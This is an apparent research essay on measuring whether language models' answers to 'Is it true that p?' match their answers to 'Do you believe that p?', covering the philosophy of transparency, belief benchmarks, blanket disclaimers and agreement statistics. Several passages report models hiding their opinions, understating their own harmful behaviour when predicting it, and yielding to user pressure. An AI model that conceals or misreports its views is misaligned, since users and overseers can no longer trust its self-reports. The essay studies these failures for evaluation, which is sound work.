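Byrne expresses the step from the world to the mind as a rule he calls BEL: "If p, believe that you believe that p." Roche's *Knowing What One Believes* explains that a person follows the rule when they recognise that p and for that reason come to believe that they believe it. Byrne thinks people mostly learn what they believe this way, whether they have just worked out that p or only remembered it.

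The rule looks reckless, but the belief it produces is always true:

1. To reason from p, a person has to accept p as a premise.
2. Accepting p as a premise involves believing it.
3. So anyone who reasons from p to "I believe that p" believes p, and their conclusion is true.

Baker makes the same point in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy* by noting that people don't believe everything that is the case, but do believe their own premises. Someone who reasons from p to "I believe that p" therefore reaches a true conclusion even if p is false. A person who mistakes a garden sprinkler for rain and concludes "I believe that it is raining" is right about their belief. The fortune-teller's customer is right about his belief for the same reason. Byrne contrasts this inference with the rule "if p, believe that you know that p", which would lead the person watching the sprinkler to conclude falsely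 that they know it is raining.

Applying the rule to someone else would often give the wrong answer, because other people don't always believe it is raining when it is. Byrne can therefore explain peculiar access as well as privileged access. He also doesn't need to posit an inner sense, because the rule requires only the concept of belief and the abilities people already use to learn about the world.

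Conlan and colleagues doubt that guaranteed truth is enough for knowledge. A person who bases a belief on an irrelevant reason seems irrational, even if the belief is bound to be true. An example in Barnett's *Cogito and Moore* helps Byrne a little. Nobody has evidence in advance for "I am now thinking of the number 36", but affirming it is perfectly reasonable because affirming it makes it true. Evidence is therefore not the only thing that can make a judgement rational. Byrne's rule is slightly different, because the premise ensures that the conclusion is true, and affirming "I believe that it is raining" without the premise would not ensure its truth. Byrne's own defence is more modest. He thinks people plainly do reason this way, and that we should assume it gives them knowledge unless someone shows otherwise.

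Conlan and colleagues also argue that people don't follow the rule at all. The star Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or it doesn't, and under the rule, everyone should believe that they believe whichever is true. But most people sensibly have no belief either way and see nothing to correct. Restricting the rule to cases where a person has concluded that p would avoid this problem, but to apply the restricted rule, the person would have to know what they had concluded, which is already knowledge of their own mind.

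These objections matter a great deal to a theory of self-knowledge but much less to a test of agreement, because a person who goes from "p" to "I believe that p" will give matching answers whether or not the step is rational or "rule" is the right word for it.

### Judging that a bridge is safe

Roche objects that the second step of Byrne's argument works only if judging something to be true is enough for believing it. A judgement may last only a second, but a belief, as usually defined, also shapes what a person does. In an example Roche takes from Christopher Peacocke, an administrator judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but her hiring decisions make it clear that she doesn't believe this. If she follows Byrne's rule, she will wrongly conclude that she does.

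Aaron Zimmerman has defended the assumption. He favors the view that the administrator believes the degrees are equal while she is thinking about it, and loses the belief when her attention moves elsewhere. This preserves Byrne's rule, but it implies that her belief disappears whenever she has a decision to make.

*Just Another Article on Moore's Paradox, but We Don't Believe That* gives a more vivid case, based on one Tamar Gendler published in 2008. Luke is visiting the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet out from the rim. He knows that competent engineers built it and has watched many people cross safely. He judges that it is safe and lets his children walk on it. But when his turn comes, he reacts as if the glass were about to give way, and he can't go. The article argues that Luke could say "It is safe, but I don't believe it is" without being irrational. On this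 account, he lacks the belief that the walkway is safe, but he need not believe it is unsafe.

One might reply that Luke believes the walkway is safe and is merely frightened. The article compares him with someone watching a horror film, who trembles as the monster approaches but feels no need to leave. Luke's fear does change what he does, so it seems to affect his beliefs in a way that the film-goer's doesn't. But someone might stay off a walkway they believe is safe just because being terrified is unpleasant. And a father who had real doubts about the glass would presumably keep his children off it.

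Suppose the article is right about Luke, and a tester asks him whether the walkway is safe and whether he believes it is. He says "Yes" to the first question. If he answers the second by considering the engineering, he says "Yes" again, and his answers agree although his self-report is false. If he instead considers that he can't take a step, he says "No", which is true but conflicts with his first answer.

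### The answers to expect

Even so, it is clear what a speaker who uses the method will say. They settle whether p and base their self-report on the result. With a further question about the opposite belief, the prediction is:

| "Is it true that p?" | "Do you believe that p?" | "Do you believe that not-p?" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |
| Can't tell | No | No |

For example, someone who denies that Sydney is the capital of Australia should say "Yes" when asked whether they believe that Sydney is not the capital.

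Byrne's rule directly supports only the two "Yes" cells under the belief questions. Someone who has concluded that p can infer "I believe that p", and the same goes for not-p. The "No" beside each "Yes" also requires assuming that the speaker doesn't hold contradictory beliefs. A person who believed both that Sydney is the capital and that it isn't could truthfully answer "Yes" to both belief questions.

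The bottom row needs separate support, because a person who can't tell whether p has no conclusion to start from. According to Conlan and colleagues, Byrne added a second rule: if you are badly placed to know whether p, believe that you don't believe it. Someone who is far from New Delhi and has seen no news from the city can conclude that they have no belief about whether it is raining there. Unlike the first rule, this one can fail, because the person may have read an Indian newspaper that morning and forgotten doing so, but still believe what it said about the rain. A clash in the bottom row is therefore weaker evidence that something has gone wrong than a clash in the top row.

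The last column is useful because some models may give the same answer to every belief question. A model that has learned to deny having beliefs will answer "No" throughout, which fits the middle column whenever its first-order answer is "No" or "Can't tell". On a set of false statements, it could therefore seem perfectly consistent. The question about not-p exposes the inconsistency, because the model should answer "Yes" to it after denying p. A model that says "Yes" to everything also fails in the last column, where it should answer "No" after affirming p. Of the 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations of answers, only three fit the table.

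### The version for credences

A tester can also ask for numbers. Let x be the probability a speaker gives when asked "How likely is it that p?", and let y be the answer to "How confident are you that p?" The prediction is

y = x,

and the speaker's stated confidence in not-p should be 1 − x. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7 should say that it is 70% confident that it will rain and 30% confident that it won't. This version avoids having to decide how much confidence the word "believe" requires, which was the difficulty with a credence of 0.6.

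The same reasoning applies to confidence, because the natural way to find out how confident one is of rain is to consider how likely rain is. Byrne has a rule for confidence too, but it is looser. As Conlan and colleagues report it, people should take themselves to hold a belief with high confidence if its credentials are good and with low confidence if they are poor. They object that people would have to judge credentials by rough cues, which can mislead. The rule also gives only "high" or "low", so the demand for equal numbers requires more than the rule does.

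Doubts about one's own credences could open a gap between the two numbers. *Knowledge of One's Own Credences (2025)* discusses a problem that goes back to David Hume. Someone has a credence of 0.95 in p and thinks so, but isn't completely sure that 0.95 is the right figure. A standard rule for combining probabilities then seems to push their credence in p below 0.95. Suppose they give a probability of 0.9 to the figure's being right, and would otherwise put p at 0.85. The result is

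0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.94.

A doubt about the new figure could lower it again, and so on, though the figure falls here only because the alternative is lower than 0.95. A speaker who adjusted for such doubts only when asked about confidence would report a slightly lower number than when asked about p, while one who just considered how likely p is would give the same number both times.

### Where the prediction breaks down

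Speakers often use "I believe" to hedge. Moran rejects, as a general account, the view that "I believe it will rain" is never about the speaker's mind and is only a hesitant way of saying that it will rain. But a speaker who is only voicing a hunch may still depart from the bottom row of the table.

The question can also be ambiguous. In Roche's example, Billy and Suzy are looking at a darkening sky, and Billy asks Suzy whether she believes there is going to be a storm. He probably just wants to talk about the weather, and Suzy can answer without any self-knowledge. García Rodríguez, in *Expression and the transparency of belief*, distinguishes asking someone whether to believe p from asking whether they already do. Someone who takes the question in the first way should answer it the same way they answer whether p is true, but their "I believe that p" may not be a report on themselves.

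Some beliefs don't change when a person's judgement does. Gertler describes Nick, who grew up believing that spilt salt brings bad luck. He now has plenty of evidence that this is superstition, and when asked whether he believes it, he considers the evidence and says "No". Yet whenever he spills salt, he feels a sense of doom and has to throw a pinch over his shoulder. If he imagined spilling some and noticed his dread, he might conclude that he still believes it. Gertler thinks he does, and that beliefs commonly survive in this way. Roche replies that considering the evidence can be a reliable way to find out what you believe without being perfect. According to Roche, people who already believe p will tend to judge that p when they consider it, provided they don't bring in new information or make new use of what they already know. Neither has figures for how often people's judgements differ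 from their beliefs, so the dispute remains open even for people.

People settle other questions only when someone asks. If a friend asks "Do you believe that it is raining?" and Gertler looks out of the window to answer, she can truthfully say "Yes" a moment later, but she may have had no belief about the rain when the friend asked. She compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by wiggling them. To report an existing belief, she would have to rely on information she already had. This is easy when the question is whether there are bicycles on the moon, which most people have never considered but can answer at once.

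Thinking about reasons can also change the belief. Gertler discusses 1993 work by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft on people's feelings about their romantic partners. People who had to explain their feelings tended to give reasons that were easy to put into words, and often changed their attitudes to fit those reasons. A tester who asks for an explanation before each answer may therefore measure a belief that the explanation helped to produce.

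A language model is in a similar position when someone asks it whether 1,517 is a prime number. It may have no stored answer and have to work one out in each conversation. If it finds that 37 × 41 = 1,517 in one conversation but not in the other, its answers will clash, even though each accurately reports what the model concluded. If it finds the factors both times, its answers will match, but this isn't evidence that it had a belief about 1,517 before it was asked.

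### Agreeing without looking inward

A speaker who uses the method answers both the first-order question and the belief question by looking at the sky. The answers match because the sky is the same each time, so George's answers would match too. A language model's answers might match even if it doesn't use the method. It could have learned from human writing that people who say "p" go on to say that they believe it, just as the models that Zheng and colleagues tested had learned Moore's paradox as a rule.

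A clash between the two answers narrows the possibilities more than a match does. If a model reliably says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and reliably denies believing it, then either it isn't answering the belief question by considering whether the claim is true, or it takes "believe" to mean something unusual. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that looks inward and a model that just considers the claim twice would each give matching answers 95% of the time, and that a model reciting a script about having no beliefs would match 50% of the time. Either of the first two models is then 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely as the third to give a match, so a match doesn't help tell those two apart. The model with the script is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 times as likely as either of the others to give a clash.

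## Writing the paired questions

No published study seems to have put exactly this pair of questions to language models and compared the answers, so testers have to write their own. A badly written test can make almost any model look consistent. For example, if all the propositions are true and familiar, a model that says "Yes" to everything gets a perfect score.

### Choosing the propositions

The set needs some propositions that the model accepts ("Canberra is the capital of Australia"), some that it rejects ("Sydney is the capital of Australia") and some that it can't decide ("The number of trees in Canberra is even"). It should also include disputed claims, such as "Humans have free will".

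The tester can't sort propositions into these groups just by reading them, because a weak model might answer that Australia's capital is Sydney. One solution is to ask each first-order question ten times beforehand and see whether the answers are nearly all "Yes", nearly all "No" or neither. Those answers shouldn't be reused in the test itself, because some propositions will have landed in the first group by luck, and counting their answers again would make the model look steadier than it is.

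Testers can draw statements from earlier studies. Zheng and colleagues had a language model generate candidates and picked 200 by hand to cover a range of topics and sentence types, but many of these suit only a story. "The side gate is closed" works when Robin says it, but a model has no information about the gate. A better source is KaBLE, a benchmark of 500 true and 500 false statements that Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). All the statements are clear-cut, but some make several claims. One false statement is that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, which gets both the pope and the religion wrong. A tester who wants to negate the proposition later should choose statements that make a single claim.

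Undecided propositions come in two kinds. Nobody has counted the trees in Canberra, so a sensible model will say "I can't tell" every time. If asked for the population of a small village in 1950, the model may guess, and guess differently in the next conversation. Both kinds are useful, but the second will produce conflicting answers by chance. The tester should switch off web search, or the model may look up the village in one conversation and not in the other.

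*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) advises against using contested claims to measure how accurate a model's beliefs are, because there is no agreed answer to mark against. A test of agreement between self-reports and first-order answers has a different purpose and needs no answer key. For example, a model that wrongly says Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says that it believes this, has given matching answers.

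For contested claims, a tester could borrow from the 38 topics that Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) wrote for Brazilian users in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. Most concern politics, economics or philosophy, but six are questions that scientists have settled and some of the public still disputes, such as whether vaccines are safe and whether homeopathy works. These six are especially useful for checking whether a topic's sensitivity affects what a model reports. A model is probably confident about both Canberra and vaccines, so if it reports beliefs about Canberra but not about vaccines, the likely reason is that vaccines are a sensitive topic.

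### Wording a pair

The two questions should be identical except for "Is it true" and "Do you believe". Each proposition then gets several versions:

| Version | First-order question | Belief question |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pair | Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia? | Do you believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia? |
| Negation | Is it true that Canberra is not the capital of Australia? | Do you believe that Canberra is not the capital of Australia? |
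| Paraphrase | Is it true that Australia's capital is Canberra? | Do you believe that Australia's capital is Canberra? |
| Models in general | As in the basic pair | Do language models believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia? |
| Another believer | James believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Is it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia? | James believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Does James believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia? |

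Any instruction about how to reply should also be the same for both questions. If the instruction gives a fixed list of options, an answer can be ambiguous. After a belief question, "Can't tell" could mean that the model can't tell whether Canberra is the capital, or that it can't tell whether it believes so. Nogueira and colleagues add that a list forces a model to pick an option even if it would have declined to answer a real user. An instruction such as "Start with Yes or No if you can, then add anything you need to" lets the model specify what it can't tell or decline to answer.

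The negations supply the third column in the table of expected answers. The "not" belongs in the proposition, not in front of "believe". If a model is asked "Do you not believe that Canberra is the capital?", both "Yes" and "No" can mean that it does believe it. Models also have trouble with negative attitudes. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), a user said "I seriously doubt that p" and asked "Do I seriously doubt that p?" When p was true, the ten models tested confirmed the doubt only 54.4% of the time.

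*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* provides a precedent for the questions about models in general. It asks about 50 questions about sentience in three versions, about "you", about large language models and about humans, and adds a negation of each version, for about 300 questions in all. Comparing the versions can show whether a self-report is about this model in particular. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict their own behaviour, including harmful behaviour, from a description of a situation. These direct self-reports had almost no correlation with what the models did (+0.04) and understated the harmful behaviour. Asking about a generic subject raised the correlation to +0.16 and removed most of the understatement, so what little the models got right probably came from knowledge of AI assistants in general. The comparison reveals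 nothing in the Canberra example, because nearly every model believes the same thing. It is more useful for obscure or contested claims, on which models differ.

Asking the same question about someone else can also show whether a model understands the word for the attitude. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a game in which models answer "Do you know for certain what the {container} currently contains?" and the same question about a teammate, B. Seven of the weaker models were right 73.8% of the time about themselves and 86.4% about B. They evidently understood "know for certain" well enough to apply it to B, so misunderstanding the phrase can't explain all their mistakes about themselves.

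### Separate conversations, then one

The main test puts each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its other answer, and repeats each question to average out the chance in sampling. In *Hidden Topics* (2026), which looks for opinions that models conceal, each yes-or-no question went to each model 100 independent times. If half of 100 answers are "Yes", the 95% margin of error on that share is

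1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.10,

or about ten percentage points either way. With 20 repeats it is about 22 points. The number of questions grows quickly: 200 propositions with their negations, in three wordings, with two questions each and ten repeats, come to 200 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 24,000 conversations. That is feasible for a program. Nguyen and Salim put 18,000 prompts to each of their models for the basic version of their experiment alone.

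Next, the tester asks both questions in one conversation, with the belief question first half the time. This instead measures whether the model keeps its answers consistent when it can see the first one. A contradiction here is harder to attribute to chance, since the model has just written "Yes, Canberra is the capital" and still denies believing it.

An early answer can have lasting effects, although the best evidence for this is hard to interpret. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each began with a question about what creative writing prompt the model would choose purely for its own enjoyment, and ended with a survey about what the writing had been like. Models that denied having preferences at the start denied having experiences at the end in 52 to 63% of conversations, compared with 10 to 16% for the rest. But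 some models deny both almost every time, which would produce such a difference even if the first answer didn't influence the second. To isolate the influence, a tester should compare the same model's answers to the belief question with and without the first-order question before it.

### KaBLE, the nearest published test

KaBLE pairs a first-order question with a question about belief, as a consistency test requires, but the belief is never the model's own. In one task, a user says "I believe that p" and asks "Is it true that p?" In another, the user says the same thing and asks "Do I believe that p?", to which the right answer is always "Yes". Other tasks replace the user with James or Mary.

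Suzgun and colleagues first tried the benchmark on 15 models. The version they published in 2025 covered 24 models and 13 tasks, with 1,000 questions per task. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the study, gives the example of telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10%".

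Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that newer models judged both true and false statements correctly about 91% of the time, but were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was attributed to a third person, as in "Mary believes that p", the drop was only 1.6%. Dolan's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's score fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models were GPT-4o, from May 2024, and those released after it, so these scores don't describe the best models of late 2026.

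A model may handle Mary's beliefs almost perfectly and still make mistakes when the believer is a participant in the conversation, such as a user who says "I believe that p." The model is also a participant when someone asks it "Do you believe that p?", so the tester should include the user as well as James in the versions about another believer.

### How much the verb matters

Nguyen and Salim took the "Do I believe that p?" task and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. They then measured the gap between a model's accuracy on true claims and on false ones, in percentage points. Averaged over the ten models, it was:

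| The user's statement | Gap |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that p" | +50 |
| "I am certain that p" | +49 |
| "I believe that p" | +28 |
| "I seriously doubt that p" | −14 |

Models varied widely around the average for "believe". With the standard order of options, the gap was 3 points for Gemma 3 27B and 61 for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. Placing "Yes" second or third in the list changed little, so a preference for the first option can't explain the result. Nguyen and Salim also tried "I am X% confident that p" on the five largest models. Accuracy stayed at 73% or higher for every value of X up to 80. At 100%, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims barely changed.

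A tester therefore can't treat "Do you think that p?" or "Are you certain that p?" as paraphrases of "Do you believe that p?" without checking. "Certain" requires more confidence, but the meaning of "vaguely remember" doesn't explain why models have so much trouble confirming it when p is false. It is safest to use "believe" throughout the main test and report other verbs separately. Averaging over wordings, as Zheng and colleagues did with five versions of each question, makes the result depend less on any single phrase, but it would hide a sharp drop in agreement on one verb.

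The prompt should also leave out the user's attitude. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel et al.) classifies how users express beliefs, including presuppositions, markers of evidence and certainty, and tone, to test how strongly each one sways a model. If a tester writes "I'm sure you believe that Canberra is the capital, don't you?", a "Yes" may only be politeness.

### A mistake that raises agreement

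Nguyen and Salim trace the failures on users' beliefs to models answering the wrong question. When the user asks "Do I believe that p?", the model works out whether p is true instead. In 42.9% of a sample of 9,000 written answers, the model mainly checked the facts. On false claims, these answers were correct 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

That is only a correlation, and some prompts might both encourage fact-checking and be harder for another reason. So Nguyen and Salim changed the instructions. Telling the models that their job was not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check the facts first lowered it to 37.2%. So the models could do the task, but often treated it as fact-checking. In Llama 3.1 8B, reducing attention to the claim while the model wrote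 its answer also raised accuracy on false claims, from 59% to 71%, but this made little difference in the other models.

In a test of the model's own beliefs, the same mistake would improve the score. Suppose a model always treats a question about belief as a question about truth, and is given 500 true statements and 500 false ones that it can judge perfectly. On KaBLE's question about the user, it says "Yes" to the true ones and "No" to the false ones, so it gets half of them right. Asked "Is it true that p?" and "Do you believe that p?", it gives matching answers for all 1,000 statements, so its agreement is 100% even though it never distinguished the two questions.

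A person who answers by transparency would also score 100%, and by almost the same steps, but they know that the two questions are different. They consider the capital of Australia to say what they themselves believe, but wouldn't do so to say what James believes, so the versions about James and the user are worth the extra effort. If a model reads that James believes Sydney is the capital and then says he doesn't, its agreement on its own beliefs may also come from confusing the two questions. If it gets James and the user right and still answers questions about its own beliefs by considering the facts, confusion is a much less likely explanation.

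The tester could also add an instruction adapted from Nguyen and Salim: "Answer about what you believe, not about whether the claim is true." A person using the transparency method would give the same answers as before. A model might switch to "No, I don't have beliefs", which would mean that its earlier answers agreed only because it took the belief question as a question about Australia. But the instruction also suggests that the two answers should differ, so a few changed answers would be only weak evidence.

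### "As an AI, I don't have beliefs"

Some models answer the belief question with a disclaimer. The published figures cover only opinions, preferences and experiences, so it is unknown how often models do this for ordinary facts.

Disclaimers about political opinions have been common for years. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) gave ten models a political questionnaire without requiring them to choose an option. Four never gave a valid answer, and even the model that did so most often gave invalid answers about a quarter of the time. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 assistants in 2026 and write that most still respond to direct questions about controversial issues with some version of "as an AI, I don't hold personal opinions".

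DeTure's figures for preferences and experiences are lower but vary widely. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experiences in 18.0%. Of the 115 models, 84 made each denial in no more than a quarter of their conversations, while models in the Qwen 3.5 family made both in 82 to 95%. The rate depended as much on the question as on the model. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences 5% of the time and experiences 85% of the time, and Kimi-K2.5's rates were 2.5% and 100%. Developers may have trained newer models differently, and beliefs about capitals are a less sensitive subject than consciousness, so a tester should measure the denial rate for each model rather than assume one.

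Several changes of wording produce fewer disclaimers, each at a cost:

- **Demanding a choice.** "You have to pick one option" removes most disclaimers, but the tester no longer finds out which models would have given one.
- **Changing the format.** Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, in five formats. Asking for an exchange rate between outcomes gave 71.9% usable answers, and a scale that graded intensity in words gave 92.3%. A new format is also a new question, however, and in Hung's data the models' preferences changed with it.
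- **Applying pressure.** Nogueira and colleagues had a simulated user press for an opinion over five turns. Many models gave way, but often by adopting whichever view the user held.
- **Defining the word.** The tester can add "By 'believe' I mean only that you would answer and act as if it were true." This deals directly with the worry that "belief" implies a human mind, but it also brings the belief question closer to the first-order one, which may raise agreement by itself.

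A reassuring introduction may not be enough to prevent denials. DeTure's survey opened with facts about how language models work and cited research on introspection, but models still made more denials in the survey than in answer to the opening question. The most informative plan is probably to run the plain wording first, then the version with the definition, and publish both sets of results. The definition should also go before the first-order question, so that the pair still differs only in the intended words.

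Whatever the wording of the belief question, the tester should count disclaimers separately from "No", because "As an AI, I don't have beliefs" doesn't address the specific proposition in the question. Suppose a model accepts 100 propositions, rejects another 100, and gives a disclaimer to every belief question. If the tester records the disclaimers as "No", the paired answers conflict for the first 100 propositions and agree for the second 100, giving a pair agreement of 50%. That figure depends entirely on what share of the tester's propositions the model rejects. Recording disclaimers as "No" also assumes that a model breaks the rational principle when it asserts p while disclaiming all belief, which is a separate question.

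Leaving out the disclaimers is no better, because they don't occur at random. Hung had to drop three models, including Claude, from the main analysis because unusable answers were concentrated in them. Disclaimers can also be concentrated in one condition. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to fill in a questionnaire about the world while taking on various identities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected to being a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes in all 173 recorded attempts, yet answered every item under the other three identities. Similarly, a model that gives disclaimers only about contested claims would look perfectly consistent if the tester kept only its answers about the easy ones.

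A program can find disclaimers by searching for stock phrases. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists phrases such as "as an AI", "as a language model" and "I do not have personal", followed by words like "opinions" or "beliefs". But the list would also catch "Yes. As an AI I don't hold beliefs the way people do, but Canberra is the capital", which does answer the question. Someone therefore has to read the flagged answers, or have another model read them and check a sample by hand. In one such check, Nguyen and Salim sorted 200 pieces of written reasoning into five types, and their labels matched the model's 82.5% of the time. Mixed answers like the one about Canberra should have their own category, so that readers can see how much the result changes when those answers count as "Yes".

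## Scoring agreement, with a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester asks a model both questions about 200 propositions, each in its own conversation, and sorts the answers into "Yes" and everything else. "No" and "I can't tell" count as the same answer here because a speaker who gives either one to "Is it true that p?" should deny believing p. The answers come out like this:

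| | "Do you believe that p?": yes | "Do you believe that p?": not yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that p?": yes | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| "Is it true that p?": not yes | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

This sorting groups rejecting a proposition with being undecided about it. A second table of the same kind, for the negated propositions, separates the two.

### Scores from a single round of answers

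Pair agreement is the share of propositions on which the two answers match:

(108 + 76) / 200 = 0.92, or 92%.

Some answers would match even if the two sets had nothing to do with each other. The model said "Yes" to 60% of the first-order questions and 56% of the belief questions. If the tester shuffled the self-reports among the propositions, the share of matches would be about

0.60 × 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.512.

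Cohen's kappa rescales pair agreement so that this chance level becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) quotes Cohen's description of it as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration". Here it is

κ = (0.92 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.84.

Neither score distinguishes the two kinds of clash. The model affirmed 120 propositions but did not report believing 12 of them. If all 12 self-reports were a plain "No", the model denied believing 10% of what it had affirmed. In the other direction, it reported believing 112 propositions but did not affirm 4 of them (3.6%).

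The exact version of McNemar's test can be used to assess whether the 12-to-4 split among the 16 clashes is more than luck. If a clash were equally likely to go either way, the probability of 4 or fewer going in the less common direction would be 2,517 / 65,536 = 0.038. Doubling this, because the split could have favored either direction, gives p ≈ 0.08. The 184 matching propositions don't affect the result. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example in which 11 of 20 cases drop out in the same way.

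The tester has to choose the test before seeing the answers. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact version too conservative and favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the split that occurred. For 12 against 4, the mid-p version gives 0.049, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 the lean is significant on that version but not on the exact one.

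### Why 92% means little until the tester asks again

The model in the earlier example, which says "Yes" to both questions with probability 0.9, gives conflicting answers in 18% of pairs. It would contradict itself just as often if the tester asked the first-order question twice, so its 82% pair agreement isn't evidence that it answers the two questions differently. Before interpreting a pair agreement of 92%, the tester needs to know the model's repeat agreement on each question.

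For one proposition, let q be the probability of "Yes" to the first-order question and r the probability of "Yes" to the belief question. With separate conversations,

- repeat agreement on the first-order question is q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q + 2q²;
- repeat agreement on the belief question is r² + (1 − r)² = 1 − 2r + 2r²;
- pair agreement is qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = 1 − q − r + 2qr.

The mean of the two repeat agreements is 1 − q − r + q² + r². Subtracting pair agreement leaves

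q² + r² − 2qr = (q − r)².

The difference is therefore zero when the model is equally likely to say "Yes" to both questions, however much its answers vary between repeats. For the same reason, pair agreement can't exceed the mean of the two repeat agreements, except through sampling error.

The same subtraction works for averages over many propositions. Suppose that the tester in the example asks everything a second time and finds repeat agreement of 94% on the first-order questions and 93% on the belief questions. The mean squared gap is then

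(0.94 + 0.93) / 2 − 0.92 = 0.015,

and its square root, about 0.12, is a typical gap of 12 percentage points between q and r. Of the 8% of pairs that clashed, 6.5 points are what the model's own unsteadiness would produce. With other repeat agreements, the same 92% would mean something else:

| Mean repeat agreement | Pair agreement | Mean squared gap | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 0 | none |
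| 93.5% | 92% | 0.015 | 12 points |
| 99% | 92% | 0.07 | 26 points |

In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) used this subtraction to test whether a question-answering system changes its answers when it gets more documents to search. On 400 questions, answers from before and after the expansion differed in meaning 21.1% of the time. But two answers to the same question differed 10.9% of the time even with the documents unchanged, so only about 10 percentage points can be attributed to the new documents.

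*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) uses an equivalent measure to compare a model's answers with and without an irrelevant sentence before the question. A version that left out the repeat agreements was about as good at predicting which answers were correct, which makes sense because unsteady answers are often wrong. A test of agreement has to include the repeat agreements, since otherwise it would count unsteadiness as a conflict between what a model affirms and what it says it believes.

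Models differ enough in steadiness for this to matter. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), answers to identical prompts, collected days or weeks apart, matched 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% for Luna. If Luna were that unsteady on both questions, it would average about 86% pair agreement even if the word "believe" had no effect on its answers. High repeat agreement is not good in itself, since a model that denies every belief is also perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) similarly points out that a model judging other models' answers would be perfectly repeatable and extremely biased if it always favoured the first option.

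### What a typical gap of 12 points can conceal

A mean squared gap of 0.015 could come from a 12-point gap on every proposition. It could also come from three propositions out of 200 on which the model always says "Yes" to one question and never to the other, with no gap anywhere else, since 3 / 200 = 0.015. The first pattern would look like a slight general reluctance to claim beliefs, while the second might mean that the model has learned to deny holding its views on three subjects.

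In Ning and Li's data, the second pattern dominated. On 40 of the 400 questions, the two answers from before the expansion matched, as did the two from after it, but the pairs differed. Those 40 questions accounted for 10.00 of the 10.25 points. A tester should therefore list the propositions with the largest gaps and read them. Some apparent reversals will be due to chance, because each question has only two answers from before the expansion and two from after it, so those propositions are worth asking about again.

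The gap may also come from wording rather than belief. "Do you believe that p?" and "Is it true that p?" are worded differently, and rewording a question can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. For Qwen-3 8B, a small model, on questions about common misconceptions, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and answers to different wordings did so 17.2% of the time. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives 0.106. The square root of that is a typical gap of about 33 points from rewording alone, nearly three times the gap in the invented example.

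As a control, the tester computes the same gap between paraphrases in the question set, such as "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" and "Is it true that Australia's capital is Canberra?", and averages it over all the propositions. If that gap is also about 12 points, the tester has no reason to attribute the gap between the first-order and belief questions to the word "believe".

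### Estimating the gap from repeated answers

Two answers to each question are the minimum for estimating repeat agreement, and more are better. If m of K answers are "Yes", the repeat agreement for that question is

[m(m − 1) + (K − m)(K − m − 1)] / [K(K − 1)],

which compares every answer with every other answer but never with itself. Pair agreement is the share of matches when every first-order answer meets every self-report.

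Suppose that 9 of 10 first-order answers and 6 of 10 self-reports are "Yes". The repeat agreements are 0.80 and 0.467, and the pair agreement is 0.58. Subtracting the pair agreement from the mean of the repeat agreements gives 0.053. Squaring the difference between the two shares would give (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Estimates made this way are too high on average, because shares based on ten answers can differ by chance even when q and r are equal, and squaring makes every such difference positive. The subtraction corrects for this, but its result can be negative for a single proposition. Ning and Li keep the negative values because raising them to zero would push the average up.

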